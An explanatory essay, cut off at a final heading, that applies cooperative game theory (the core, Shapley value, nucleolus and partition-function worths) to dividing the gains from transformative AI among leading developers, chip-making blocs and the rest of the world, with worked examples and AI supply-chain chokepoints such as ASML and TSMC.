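# Dividing the gains from advanced AI by the core, the Shapley value and the nucleolus

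## The question and the basic terms

Cooperative game theory studies parties who can earn more together than apart, and how they might divide the proceeds. Its best-known division rules are the core, the Shapley value and the nucleolus. All three start from what each possible group of parties could earn without the others. Economists and political scientists have applied them to problems ranging from dividing the cost of a shared water plant to measuring the power of political parties in a parliament.

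Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, would pose the same kind of division problem on a much larger scale. Nobody can build it and profit from it alone. A developer (a company or public project that trains the most capable AI models) needs advanced chips, large amounts of electricity and a government that lets it operate. Chip makers need someone who can turn chips into a working model. Both need customers, many of them abroad. If the gains are very large, how much should each party get? Can a formula answer this, or would it only convert its users' starting assumptions into numbers?

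The developers have the most obvious claim, since they own the models. Their home states can tax, license or forbid the work. Suppliers of chips and energy control inputs that nobody can quickly replace. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, points out that the most advanced chips are in a handful of rich countries and that other countries have to rent them. The remaining claimants are other states and the public, whose claim need not rest on having supplied anything. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing directly to it. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing money, sharing access to finished AI systems, and sharing the resources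 for building them, such as computing power. Benefit sharing is the usual name for deliberate efforts to spread income from AI, access to it or the inputs for building it beyond those who control them. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public 50% of the largest AI companies (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A good division rule would give a reason for choosing half rather than, say, a tenth, and the result would be the same whoever applied it.

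### Binding agreements

The kind of game theory most people know is called non-cooperative. Each player chooses a strategy, and nobody can compel anybody else. Players can reach an agreement only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party will still find it worthwhile to keep to it when the time comes. The strength of this approach is its detail, but Serrano (2007) observes in *Cooperative Games* that its predictions can be highly sensitive to those details. For example, changing who speaks first or who knows what may change the outcome.

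The analysis of strategies can also allow too many outcomes. Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, describes a seller who meets the same buyer every day and chooses the quality of the goods each time. High quality is worth 0 to the seller and 3 to the buyer, medium quality 3 and 2, and low quality 4 and 0. If the buyer stays away, both get 0. If the two can observe past behaviour perfectly and care enough about the future, any weighted average of these four outcomes can arise from strategies that neither side has reason to abandon. The seller might average 3 and the buyer 2, or the seller might take nearly 4 and leave the buyer next to nothing. Analysing their strategies doesn't determine which outcome they should choose.

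Cooperative game theorists assume that players can sign binding agreements. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, gives the example of two parties in a parliament that sign a pact on how to vote. When such pacts are possible, the theorist can leave out the players' moves and list only the groups and the amount each group can get. The question is then who receives how much of that amount.

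A cooperative model is attractive for studying the gains from AI because it doesn't need to specify who would take part in the negotiations or who would make the first offer, which nobody knows. It can help states decide what to sign, but it assumes that the agreement will be binding. A company that breaks a contract can end up in court, whereas there is often no court that can compel a state to return to a treaty it has abandoned.

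Such a rule can serve as a forecast or as advice. Serrano treats the core mainly as a forecast that, where groups are free to leave, the division will give no group a reason to do so. In the same article, Serrano treats the Shapley value mainly as advice, based on the principle that those who contribute more to the groups they join should receive more. Serrano acknowledges that authors sometimes disagree about this classification. The distinction is still useful for AI, because a division could be fair and yet have no chance of being accepted by the parties strong enough to refuse it.

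### Players, coalitions and worth

A player is any party that can enter an agreement, such as a firm, a state, or a bloc of states that acts as one. A coalition is any group of one or more players that can act together. The grand coalition contains all the players. With *n* players there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible coalitions, so three players can form seven and ten players can form 1,023.

The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is what its members can secure without the others when they cooperate fully. Worth can be a saving rather than income. Kalai describes three municipalities, E, W and S, that each need a water purification plant. Building alone would cost E $20 million, W $30 million and S $50 million. A joint plant would cost $40 million for E and W, $60 million for E and S, and $80 million for either W and S or all three. A coalition's worth here is what it saves, the sum of its members'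 separate costs minus their joint cost. E and W save $10 million, E and S save $10 million, W and S save nothing, and all three together save $20 million. Nobody saves anything without E, the town with the smallest separate cost, which is easier to see from the worths than from the costs.

Vote counts can mislead in a similar way. If a law needs 50 votes, Kalai notes, then parties with 12, 38 and 49 votes are equally strong, because any two of them can pass the law and none can do it alone. Judging a party's bargaining position in AI by the size of its investment would be a similar mistake. The AI case is also harder to analyze than a vote, because someone has to estimate what each group would earn if the others stayed out.

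A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount it adds to the coalition's worth by joining. Town W adds 10 when it joins E, 10 when it joins E and S together, and nothing when it joins S alone. A player has a marginal contribution for each group it might join, and much of the disagreement between division rules is over which of these should count.

Theorists usually also assume that the game is superadditive. This means that two coalitions with no member in common can do at least as well together as apart:

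v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

In *Coalitional Game Theory*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham consider the assumption of superadditivity justified when coalitions can always work without interfering with one another, because a merged group could then carry on as two and produce at least as much. In a superadditive game the grand coalition produces the largest total, so theorists tend to assume that it forms and ask only how to divide the total. Jackson and colleagues caution that whether everyone joins can depend on having chosen the right way to divide. Superadditivity itself could also fail in some AI cases. Two projects that merge might leak each other's secrets, or lose more to bureaucracy than they gain from scale.

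Transferable utility is the assumption that players can pass gains to one another one for one, as they roughly can with money. It allows v(S) to be a single number. Kalai gives conditions under which the assumption is accurate: each player's utility is the value of the outcome plus the money received, and the players have enough funds to make the payments. A million dollars then counts as much for a rich company as for a poor state, which is a strong simplification. Among forms of benefit sharing, cash fits the assumption best. Computing power fits it less well. Clare and colleagues point out that sharing the resources for AI development could spread technology with dangerous uses, and that risk is a loss to the giver that is not a gain to any recipient. They also doubt that money would satisfy states that want to take part in developing AI themselves.

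An imputation is a division of the whole total that gives every player at least what it could earn alone. If xᵢ is the payment to player i and N is the grand coalition, the payments must add up to v(N), and each xᵢ must be at least v({i}). Kalai calls these two conditions uncontroversial, and they exclude very little. Among the three towns, any split of the $20 million in savings is an imputation as long as no town pays more than it would have paid by itself, so one town could keep all $20 million.

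### Where the rules came from

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern founded the theory in 1944 with their book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Forgó credits them with the model of players and worths that most analysts have used ever since. But they considered only constant-sum games, in which the worth of any coalition and the worth of everyone outside it add up to the same total, so the two sides gain nothing by joining forces. The case of AI is interesting because the two sides might gain a lot by doing so, and the later rules also apply to such games.

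The core is the set of divisions under which no coalition could earn more by leaving. Serrano traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 of "final settlements". Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley brought it into game theory in the 1950s. In 1953 Shapley also proposed the Shapley value, which pays each player its marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the players could arrive. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as an unbiased measure of what a player can expect to add to a randomly formed coalition. Schmeidler (1969) introduced the nucleolus in *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game*. A coalition's excess, or complaint, is its worth minus what its members receive. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

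### Three parties and 100 to divide

A three-player example is enough to show how these rules work. Let A be the leading AI developer together with its home state, B the bloc of countries that makes the advanced chips, and C the rest of the world. The numbers are invented and measure gains beyond what each party would have without transformative AI, scaled so that the total is 100.

| Coalition | Worth | What the number stands for |
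|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 0 | A has the researchers but not the chips; B has chips but nobody to train a leading model; C has customers, energy and data but neither of the other two |
| A and B | 96 | The best developer has the best chips, and the two can sell to their own large markets |
| A and C | 40 | A makes do with older chips, helped by C's energy, data and customers, and the resulting systems are weaker |
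| B and C | 0 | Chips and customers are there, but no developer at the frontier |
| A, B and C | 100 | Everything in the first partnership, plus a somewhat larger market and wider use |

The game is superadditive, as the table shows. A is a veto player, meaning that every coalition without it is worth nothing. C adds 40 if it joins A alone, only 4 if A and B are already working together, and nothing if it joins B. B adds 96 to A, 60 to A and C, and nothing to C. Readers who think the rest of the world matters more than this to the value of AI may want to dispute the 96, because it makes C nearly dispensable once A and B have agreed.

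Since each player alone is worth 0, an imputation is any three non-negative payments that add up to 100. Readers may find it useful to write down which one they think is fair before seeing what the rules yield. Equal thirds is simple, and C may well contain most of the people. But nothing happens without A, which might entitle A to most of the 100. Or perhaps A and B, as the productive pair, should take 48 each and leave C the 4 that it adds by joining them.

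The three rules also give different results. The core allows a range of divisions, while the Shapley value and the nucleolus each select exactly one. Those two divisions differ, and C receives four times as much under the Shapley value as under the nucleolus. The rules can also differ when the numbers are not invented. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026) applies two of them to the gains that countries could make by bringing their agreements with one another into line. In that case, the core gives everything to the indispensable countries, while the Shapley value also gives a share to countries that are not indispensable but can still decide the outcome.

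## Deciding what each group could earn without the others

In a real negotiation over the gains from AI, everybody would first have to agree on who the players are. Somebody would then have to defend every entry in the table of worths, including the 96 that A (the leading developer with its home state) and B (the chip-making bloc) can earn without C (the rest of the world).

### Who counts as a player

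Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, define a coalition as a group that can coordinate agreements among its members while it deals non-cooperatively with everyone else. This definition is a reasonable test of whether a group can count as one player. A company passes because its directors can sign a contract and its managers can carry it out. A developer and its home state may not pass, because even though both want to keep the lead, they could disagree over taxes, export licences or military use, and either might then look for a better deal without the other.

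Counting a developer and its government as one player or two changes the division even if nothing else changes. The partnership between A and B alone is worth 96. Neither side can earn anything without the other, so a rule that treats equally necessary players equally would give each of them 48. Now suppose A's developer and government are listed separately, and both are as indispensable as B. The same rule gives each of the three players 32, so A's side gets 64 in total and B gets 16 less than before. B could respond by listing its chip designers, factories and toolmakers as three indispensable players, which would raise its side's total to 57.6.

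The split can also hurt the developer. If the government could take over the models and run them with B for a worth of 72, the developer would add only 24 to the partnership. A developer that could move abroad would weaken its government in the same way. A table that lists the developer and the government as one player shows none of this.

The public is harder to treat as a player, because eight billion people can't sign a contract or jointly withhold anything, so they are not a coalition by Ray and Vohra's definition. States can act for their own citizens, and C stands for a large number of such states. Treating C as a single player is generous to them, because it assumes that they would bargain as one. If C were instead treated as ten separate countries, any nine of which could supply the whole of the 4 that C adds to A and B, no single country would add anything to the complete group.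 Analysts who divided the cost of a water project in southern Sweden faced a similar choice, and grouped the municipalities into blocs before calculating anything.

A trustee, such as an international fund, could also sign for the public. But a trustee with nothing to withhold adds nothing to any coalition, so a rule based on contributions would give it no share. A share for the public has to come through states that have something to offer, or from a principle that doesn't depend on worth.

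### What the outsiders do in the meantime

A coalition's worth can be defined simply as what it can secure without the others if they can't affect that amount, but in AI they usually can. They may race the coalition, sell a cheaper product, copy its models or attack its data centres. An effect like these, of one coalition's actions on the payoff of those outside it, is called an externality.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Each firm's profits rise with its own capabilities and fall with its rival's. If the more capable firm outpaces safety research, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Cooperation can also do damage, as Kapelko (2026) shows in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* with a model of two laboratories that pool computing power and data. The deal makes their systems more valuable, so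 they release them sooner and spend less time on safety. Kapelko sets the probability of a safe release after τ years of safety research at 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of that research. With an illustrative λ of 0.2, a safe release is 63% likely after five years of research but only 45% likely after three. If a disaster would cost 500, cutting the research from five years to three raises the expected damage from 184 to 274. Kapelko proposes that a broker arrange such deals, charge the laboratories for the extra damage and spend the fee on safety research. Without such a fee, the two laboratories' joint worth overstates what their deal adds for everyone.

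How outsiders will behave was for a long time "a major unsolved problem" in defining the core for such cases, according to Chander and Tulkens (1994), in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*. Game theorists have proposed several answers. Write *a* for what coalition S does, *b* for what the outsiders do, and *u*(*a*, *b*) for what S then earns. The alpha worth is the most that S can guarantee itself if the outsiders do their worst:

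v_α(S) = max over *a* of (min over *b* of *u*(*a*, *b*)).

The beta worth is the lowest level to which the outsiders can hold S if S can respond to what they do:

v_β(S) = min over *b* of (max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *b*)).

A group's alpha and beta worths differ in who has to commit first. For example, suppose a developer can protect either its data centres or its stored models, but not both, and keeps 10 if it repels an attack and nothing if it doesn't. If the developer has to choose first, the attackers attack whichever one it left unprotected, so its alpha worth is 0. If it can see which one the attackers have chosen before it decides, it protects that one, so its beta worth is 10.

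The gamma worth assumes that outsiders pursue their own interests rather than try to hurt S. S acts as one player, and each outsider acts alone. The worth is what S earns in a Nash equilibrium, where each player does what is best for itself given what the others are doing.

A race between two parties is enough to make alpha and gamma give different values. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) contains an illustrative payoff table in which two parties get 5 each if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The winner gets less than 5 because racing is dangerous for the winner too. Suppose also that each gets 1 if both race.

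| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | Leader 5, rival 5 | Leader 0, rival 3 |
| **Leader races** | Leader 3, rival 0 | Leader 1, rival 1 |

Acting alone, the leader can guarantee itself 1 by racing, whereas holding back would leave it with 0 if a hostile rival raced. Its alpha worth is therefore 1. Its beta worth is also 1, because a rival that races can hold it to that. But a rival that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to race against a leader that holds back, because it would get 3 by racing and 5 by holding back. When both hold back, neither wants to change course, so the leader's gamma worth is 5.

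The two parties can earn 10 together. An agreement creates a gain of 8 for them to bargain over if we use the alpha worths of 1 each, but no gain if we use the gamma worths of 5 each, since both would have held back anyway.

Gamma also gives a second answer. Both parties racing is a Nash equilibrium too, because neither wants to be the only one to stop, and the leader's worth in it is 1. Fudenberg and Koh find the same ambiguity in their richer model. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and holding back is not. When the risk is high, the reverse is true, and in between, both are equilibria. Assigning a gamma worth for AI therefore requires a view on how dangerous the technology is and, in the middle range, on whether the parties trust each other.

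The terms of an agreement can change these worths too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the stability of an AI agreement between two blocs as depending largely on how much defecting first would improve a bloc's chance of winning the race. A treaty with good inspections could reduce that advantage, and therefore what each bloc could earn by leaving.

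Atay and Trudeau (2024), in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*, reject both alpha and beta because each assumes that outsiders are trying to hurt the coalition. They assume instead that outsiders maximise their own joint benefit, and they ask what a coalition gets if it moves first or last. Suppose the factories can supply 100,000 chips and two developers could each use 70,000. The one that buys first gets 70,000 and the other gets 30,000. Atay and Trudeau use the worse outcome as a lower bound on what a developer should receive and the better one as an upper bound. They prove that if other players can only narrow a coalition's options, some division respects both bounds for every coalition. This result is useful for sharing out a scarce input, but it doesn't cover the race itself, because their model assumes that a player's revenue depends only on its own actions,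 whereas a developer's revenue also depends on how good its rival's product is.

### When worth depends on who else has teamed up

Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, avoided choosing one assumption about outsiders. A partition is a way of sorting all the players into separate groups, and a partition function gives a coalition's worth in every partition that includes it. This requires a much longer table, with 10 entries instead of 7 for three players and 562,595 instead of 1,023 for ten.

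For the rest of the world in the running example, the extra detail matters a great deal. The original table put C's worth alone at 0, measured against a world without transformative AI. That is plausible if A and B also go their separate ways, because then nobody builds it. But if A and B work together without C, some of C's industries may lose their markets and its governments may lose influence. Put that loss at 10:

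| What A and B do | C's worth alone |
|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 0 |
| They form a partnership | −10 |

C's worth is 0 under the gamma version, which assumes that the outsiders act singly, and −10 under the delta version, which assumes that they form one bloc. Measured against −10, a treaty that left C at −5 would count as an improvement for C, even though C would be worse off than if nobody had built the technology.

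*Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens, 2006) describes gamma as the assumption that, after a defection, the remaining parties stop cooperating with one another. Chander and Tulkens developed it for pollution treaties, and much of the cooperative game theory on climate agreements uses it. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate view, in which a country that leaves should expect the remaining coalition neither to collapse completely nor to carry on unchanged. For AI, gamma seems to overstate what C could earn alone, because A and B can earn 96 together and so have no reason to stop cooperating when C leaves.

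*Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) also uses probabilities, defining a coalition's worth as its average over the partitions it thinks might form, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If C is 90% sure that A and B will stay together, its worth is −9. These beliefs can be wrong, so a group that is too optimistic about leaving can block an agreement that would have been good for it. *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities* (Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 2017) describes a method that sets the weights by formula instead. With two outsiders, the weights are one half each, so C's worth is −5.

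When a coalition's worth depends on how the other players are grouped, the Shapley value also stops being a single rule. *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013) proves that Shapley's original conditions still select one division, but only after someone has defined a marginal contribution. That definition must specify whether a player who leaves a coalition stands alone or joins another group. Different choices produce different values, and some of the results are odd. Suppose the rest of the world is worth 1 if two rival powers have a safety pact and 0 if they don't, and all three together are also worth 1. Roger Myerson's 1977 extension of the Shapley value, the earliest, gives the whole 1 to the rest of the world and nothing to the two powers, even though their pact makes it safe. Macho-Stadler and colleagues consider this a problem, and their averaging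 method gives the rest of the world one half and each power a quarter.

### Gains that sharing doesn't use up

So far we have treated the gains like money, where what one player receives, another can't have. A trained model is different because a developer can copy it at almost no cost. *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) studies groups that pool their data to train a model and then receive access to it. Its examples include hospitals that build a diagnostic tool together and libraries that train a model to read old handwriting.

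Shapley's efficiency condition, which requires the payments to add up to the worth of the whole group, fits badly here. If copies of the model are free, every member could receive the full worth. Requiring this would maximise the total benefit but leave no way to reward those who contributed more. Filter and colleagues therefore ask only for weak efficiency, which requires at least one member to receive the full worth and lets the others receive anything up to it. In practice, members who receive less would get a less accurate model or restricted access.

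To settle how much less, they add a condition that they call balanced reciprocity. For any two members *i* and *j* of a coalition C, *i* must gain as much from the presence of *j* as *j* gains from the presence of *i*:

M_i(C) − M_i(C without *j*) = M_j(C) − M_j(C without *i*),

where M_i(C) is the reward of *i* when C forms. The idea is that nobody should be able to extract concessions by threatening to leave, because both members of any pair would lose the same amount.

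Their mechanism builds up the rewards from small coalitions to large ones. Suppose three players are worth 1, 2 and 3 alone, and each coalition is worth the sum of its members' worths. When players 1 and 2 cooperate, their joint model is worth 3. Player 2 gets all of it, a gain of 1, so player 1 must also gain 1 and gets 2. By the same reasoning, players 1 and 3 get 2 and 4, and players 2 and 3 get 4 and 5. When all three cooperate, player 3 gets the full 6. Adding player 1 raises player 3's reward from 5 to 6, so adding player 3 must also raise player 1's reward by 1, from 2 to 3. Adding player 2 raises player 3's reward from 4 to 6, so adding player 3 must raise player 2's reward from 3 to 5. Filter and colleagues prove that for any game in which extra members never reduce a coalition's worth, this procedure gives the only rewards that satisfy both conditions, provided that players outside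 a coalition receive what they could earn alone.

An earlier approach scales up the Shapley value until the largest contributor receives the full worth. In this example it gives 2, 4 and 6, and reciprocity fails because player 3 gains 1 from player 1's presence, while player 1 gains only 0.5 from player 3's. Filter and colleagues have since tried another measure of contribution. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) credits a participant with the proportion by which it improves the model, so raising accuracy from 10% to 20% counts for far more than raising it from 90% to 92%.

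Two features of the reciprocity mechanism would cause trouble with AI. First, it is wasteful, giving out a total of 14 when everyone could have had a reward of 6, for a total of 18. Providers of commercial services similarly sell cheaper versions with fewer features, but this is much harder to defend for a cure. Second, a newcomer can make an existing member worse off even though nothing has run out. In a four-player example from the same paper, player 2 gets 7 in a group with players 3 and 4, but only 5 once player 1 joins. Player 1 can replace player 2, so the others would lose nothing if player 2 left. A country with valuable medical data might therefore oppose letting in a second such country.

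Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Profit, chips and doses of a cure are rival, but knowledge, such as the formula for the cure, is not. A strategic lead is an extreme case of a rival good, because it disappears if everyone shares it. Access to a model lies somewhere in between. Copying the model is free, but running it takes chips, and the owner loses customers by giving it to a competitor. Fudenberg and Koh's profit function can be used to measure that loss. Suppose that one step forward in capability multiplies a firm's own profit by 1.35 and its competitor's by 0.90. If the leader shares the step, both firms' profits grow by a factor of about 1.22. Compared with keeping the step to itself, sharing lowers the leader's profit by about a tenth and raises the follower's by about a third.

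The 100 in the running example makes sense only for rival gains, meaning gains that one party can have only if the others go without. If it included a cure worth 10 to each party, a division that left C with 4 would mean withholding the cure from C or charging C 6 for it, even though giving it away would cost almost nothing. It would be better to distribute the cure separately and apply the division rule to the profits.

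### Forecasts and threats

Nobody has seen transformative AI yet, so every worth is a forecast, and forecasts of AI's gains differ widely. If every worth were ten times as large, all three rules would give every player ten times as much, and the percentages would stay the same. Parties that disagree about the overall size of the gains, such as whether AI will add one trillion dollars or fifty trillion, could therefore still sign an agreement on shares.

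Disagreement about what the smaller groups could do is more serious. If A and B could earn only 70 without the rest of the world, C would add 30 to the total instead of 4. If the two figures are equally likely, the expected worth of A and B is 83 and C adds 17. But there is no past case to estimate that probability from, and A and B have an obvious reason to argue for the higher figure. Using expected worth also assumes that the parties don't mind risk, which is more realistic for a large technology company than for a poor state.

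A group's worth can also depend on force or theft. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Suppose that C could sabotage enough data centres to cut what A and B earn together from 96 to 60. C's contribution to the whole group would rise from 4 to 40, but 36 of that would come from not attacking. Or suppose that B and C could steal A's models and earn 50 with them. A would no longer be a veto player, and it would add 50 to the whole group rather than 100.

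A forecast should probably count such threats if they are credible, because negotiators will take them into account. As advice, a rule that counts them would reward extortion and give every state a reason to invest in sabotage. The gamma worth solves only part of this problem, because it excludes attacks that would hurt the attacker more than help it, but not theft that benefits the thief. Atay and Trudeau's objection to alpha and beta has the same limit, since it concerns whether a threat is credible, not whether it is just.

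One remedy is to calculate each group's worth from lawful actions only, so that B may refuse to sell chips but may not steal models. It is hard to decide which actions to allow, because a country cut off from advanced chips may regard the refusal itself as coercion. In the running example, B's entire contribution depends on its right to refuse. If A and C could demand the chips at cost, they could earn nearly 100 between them and B would add almost nothing.

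## The core and the threat to leave

Suppose a draft agreement gives the leading developer with its home state (A) and the chip-making bloc (B) 90 of the 100 between them. They could earn 96 without the rest of the world (C), so they would have a good reason to refuse. The core is the set of divisions that give no group such a reason. In symbols, a division *x* is in the core if the payments add up to v(N) and, for every coalition S,

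Σ xᵢ (over the members of S) ≥ v(S).

In the running example, nobody may get less than 0, and the pairs add three more conditions:

x_A + x_B ≥ 96, x_A + x_C ≥ 40, x_B + x_C ≥ 0.

The total is 100, so if A and B must get at least 96, C can get at most 4. Likewise, B can get at most 60. A gets the rest, which is between 36 and 100. C's maximum is what it adds by joining A and B. In general, no player gets more in the core than it adds by joining all the others, because otherwise the others would do better without it.

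The core therefore includes 48 each for A and B with 4 for C. It also includes 100 for A and nothing for B or C. This very unequal division is stable because B and C earn nothing without A. Equal thirds is outside the core, because A and B would get about 67 together but could earn 96 by leaving.

C would do even worse if it bargained as ten interchangeable countries instead of one bloc. Each country would get zero in every core division, whereas a united C could get up to 4.

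### When no division is stable

Suppose three blocs have similar AI industries. Any two could earn 80 together, all three could earn 100, and none could earn anything alone. If they split the 100 equally, each gets 33.3, but two of them could leave and take 40 each. The excluded bloc could then offer one of the two 45 and keep 35 for itself. The bloc now left out could make its own offer, and so on.

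No division would end this process. Each of the three pairs demands at least 80, or 240 in total. Each bloc belongs to two pairs, so adding up what the pairs receive counts the 100 twice and gives only 200. The core is empty, even though the blocs earn the most by staying together. Serrano finds the same instability in a parliament of 100 seats where one party has 35 and five parties have 13 each. If the large party takes everything, the five small ones can combine and take a fifth each. The large party can then win over two of them by offering each a third.

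Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 proved exactly when a core is empty. Imagine that each player has one unit of time to divide among the coalitions it belongs to, and that a coalition operating half the time earns half its worth. Write w(S) for the fraction of the time that coalition S operates. These fractions are balancing weights if, for every player, the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that the core contains at least one division if and only if, for every set of balancing weights,

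Σ w(S) v(S) ≤ v(N).

In other words, no part-time schedule may earn more than everyone working together full time. The three blocs fail this test because if each pair operates half the time, they earn 3 × ½ × 80 = 120, more than the 100 all three earn together. In the running example, the same schedule earns only ½ × (96 + 40 + 0) = 68. The best alternative to full cooperation is for A and B to work together all the time, which earns 96, so the core isn't empty.

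Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London prove the theorem by showing that the best schedule earns exactly the smallest total that would satisfy every coalition. For the three blocs, that total is 120, or 40 each, so an outside contribution of 20 would make their agreement stable.

Without that contribution, somebody has to accept less than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose every coalition except the grand coalition tolerates a shortfall of up to ε. The least core is the set of divisions that satisfy them all with the smallest possible ε. The three pairs together demand 240 − 3ε, and only 200 is available, so ε must be at least 40/3, or about 13.3. Each pair then gets 66.7, which is possible only if each bloc gets 33.3. We can interpret ε as what a coalition loses by leaving. If any pair that left lost 13.3, perhaps because it no longer had access to shared research, no pair could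 gain by leaving the equal split.

If the core isn't empty, ε can be negative, in which case it measures a safety margin. In the running example, the largest margin every coalition can have is 2. C gets 2 instead of the 0 it could earn alone, and A and B together get 98 instead of 96. Paying C more would reduce the margin of A and B, and paying it less would reduce its own. B could still receive anything from 2 to 58, so the least core doesn't determine the split between A and B.

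### One supplier and two developers

The core gives especially little to players who are easy to replace. Suppose one company supplies a tool that is essential for making chips, and two developers are equally good at using those chips. The supplier and either developer can earn 100 together. Adding the second developer leaves the total at 100, and no group without the supplier earns anything.

The supplier and the first developer must together get at least 100, so nothing remains for the second. The same argument applied to the supplier and the second developer leaves nothing for the first, so the only core division gives the supplier all 100. If the first developer were getting 10, the second could offer to do the work for 5, and the first could reply with an offer of 2. *Coalitional games*, a set of lecture notes, gives the same example with two left-hand gloves and one right-hand glove,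 where only a pair has value. It also argues that one would hardly expect the owner of the right-hand glove to get everything, since that glove is worthless alone. The Shapley value gives that owner two thirds of the pair's value.

The result can change completely if one more supplier enters. Suppose there are two suppliers and two developers, who form two partnerships that earn 100 each. The core then allows any split of the 100, as long as both partnerships split it the same way. The result is just as extreme in large markets. The suppliers get everything if there are 1,000 of them and 1,001 developers, and nothing if those numbers are swapped. This makes the core a poor guide when nobody is sure of the exact numbers.

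The supplier's advantage also depends on the developers competing with each other. If the supplier had enough tools for both developers, and each could earn a separate 100, the total would be 200. Each developer would then add 100 to the total and could get up to 100 in the core. A single supplier is most powerful when its customers want more than it can make, or when they all compete for the same market.

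The core also interests economists because of its connection to competitive markets. In a competitive equilibrium, every trader takes prices as given and supply equals demand. Serrano explains that, when people trade goods that already exist, every such equilibrium lies in the core. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that, if the economy contains enough copies of each trader, some coalition can block any division that isn't competitive. Robert Aumann proved in 1964 that, with a continuum of traders, each too small to affect prices, the core contains exactly the competitive divisions.

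The theorems are about small traders, and some companies in the AI supply chain are very large, so the theorems don't show that the market will find a core division of the gains from AI by itself. They also take initial ownership as given. If a few companies own the models and the factories, a competitive outcome reflects that ownership without justifying it.

### Single sources in the AI supply chain

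The Dutch company ASML comes closest to the indispensable supplier in the example. It is the only producer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that these machines have no current alternative for chips at five nanometres and below, which include the most advanced AI processors. A Chinese manufacturer has made seven-nanometre chips by printing several patterns on the same wafer with older machines, but this is expensive and produces more defective chips. A Chinese laboratory also reportedly built an EUV prototype in 2025 with the help of former ASML engineers. Gilli and colleagues argue that copying the hardware would not be enough for competitive production at scale.

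*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, compares this with other inputs, using market figures for 2025:

| Input | Largest supplier's share |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory | about 90% (TSMC) |
| AI processors | 86% (Nvidia) |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors | about 57%, with two other producers |

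A company is a veto player only if the others can't manage without it, so a large market share isn't enough. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). But TSMC can't keep up with demand, and customers are looking elsewhere. TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026) cites a report that Samsung had orders from, or was negotiating with, Google, Nvidia, Tesla and others. Amazon and Google were also reportedly considering Samsung in December 2026, as Lee (2026) notes in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*. If Samsung's yield, the share of its chips that work, is too low, it will be only a partial substitute for TSMC.

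The scarce input also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and finds several distinct phases of shortage since then. An agreement that fixed shares based on one year's shortage could be outside the core a few years later.

ASML isn't the only indispensable player. In its annual report for 2025, ASML names Carl Zeiss SMT as its only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, and warns that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss ended the relationship. It also needs export licences for its EUV machines, so governments can block its sales. When every coalition earns either everything or nothing, the core gives everything to the veto players, in any proportion. The core therefore doesn't determine how ASML, Zeiss and their governments should divide the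 gains.

This also makes it hard to test the core against what ASML earns. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML made a profit of €4.96 billion on sales of €11.7 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). That profit is far less than the total gains of the industry that depends on its machines. ASML expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, which should strengthen its position. But its two largest customers accounted for 38% of its sales in 2025, so losing them would hurt it too.

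Individual developers are easier to replace. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all train leading models, and if one of them stayed out of an agreement, the other two could do much of its work. But all three are American, so the US government could restrict them all. Suppose we split A into a government and three perfectly interchangeable developers. The group would lose nothing if any one developer left, so every core division would give the developers nothing, and the government could claim whatever A would have received. Real developers each have their own staff and computing power, so they aren't perfectly interchangeable and could claim something.

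### Should an AI agreement lie in the core?

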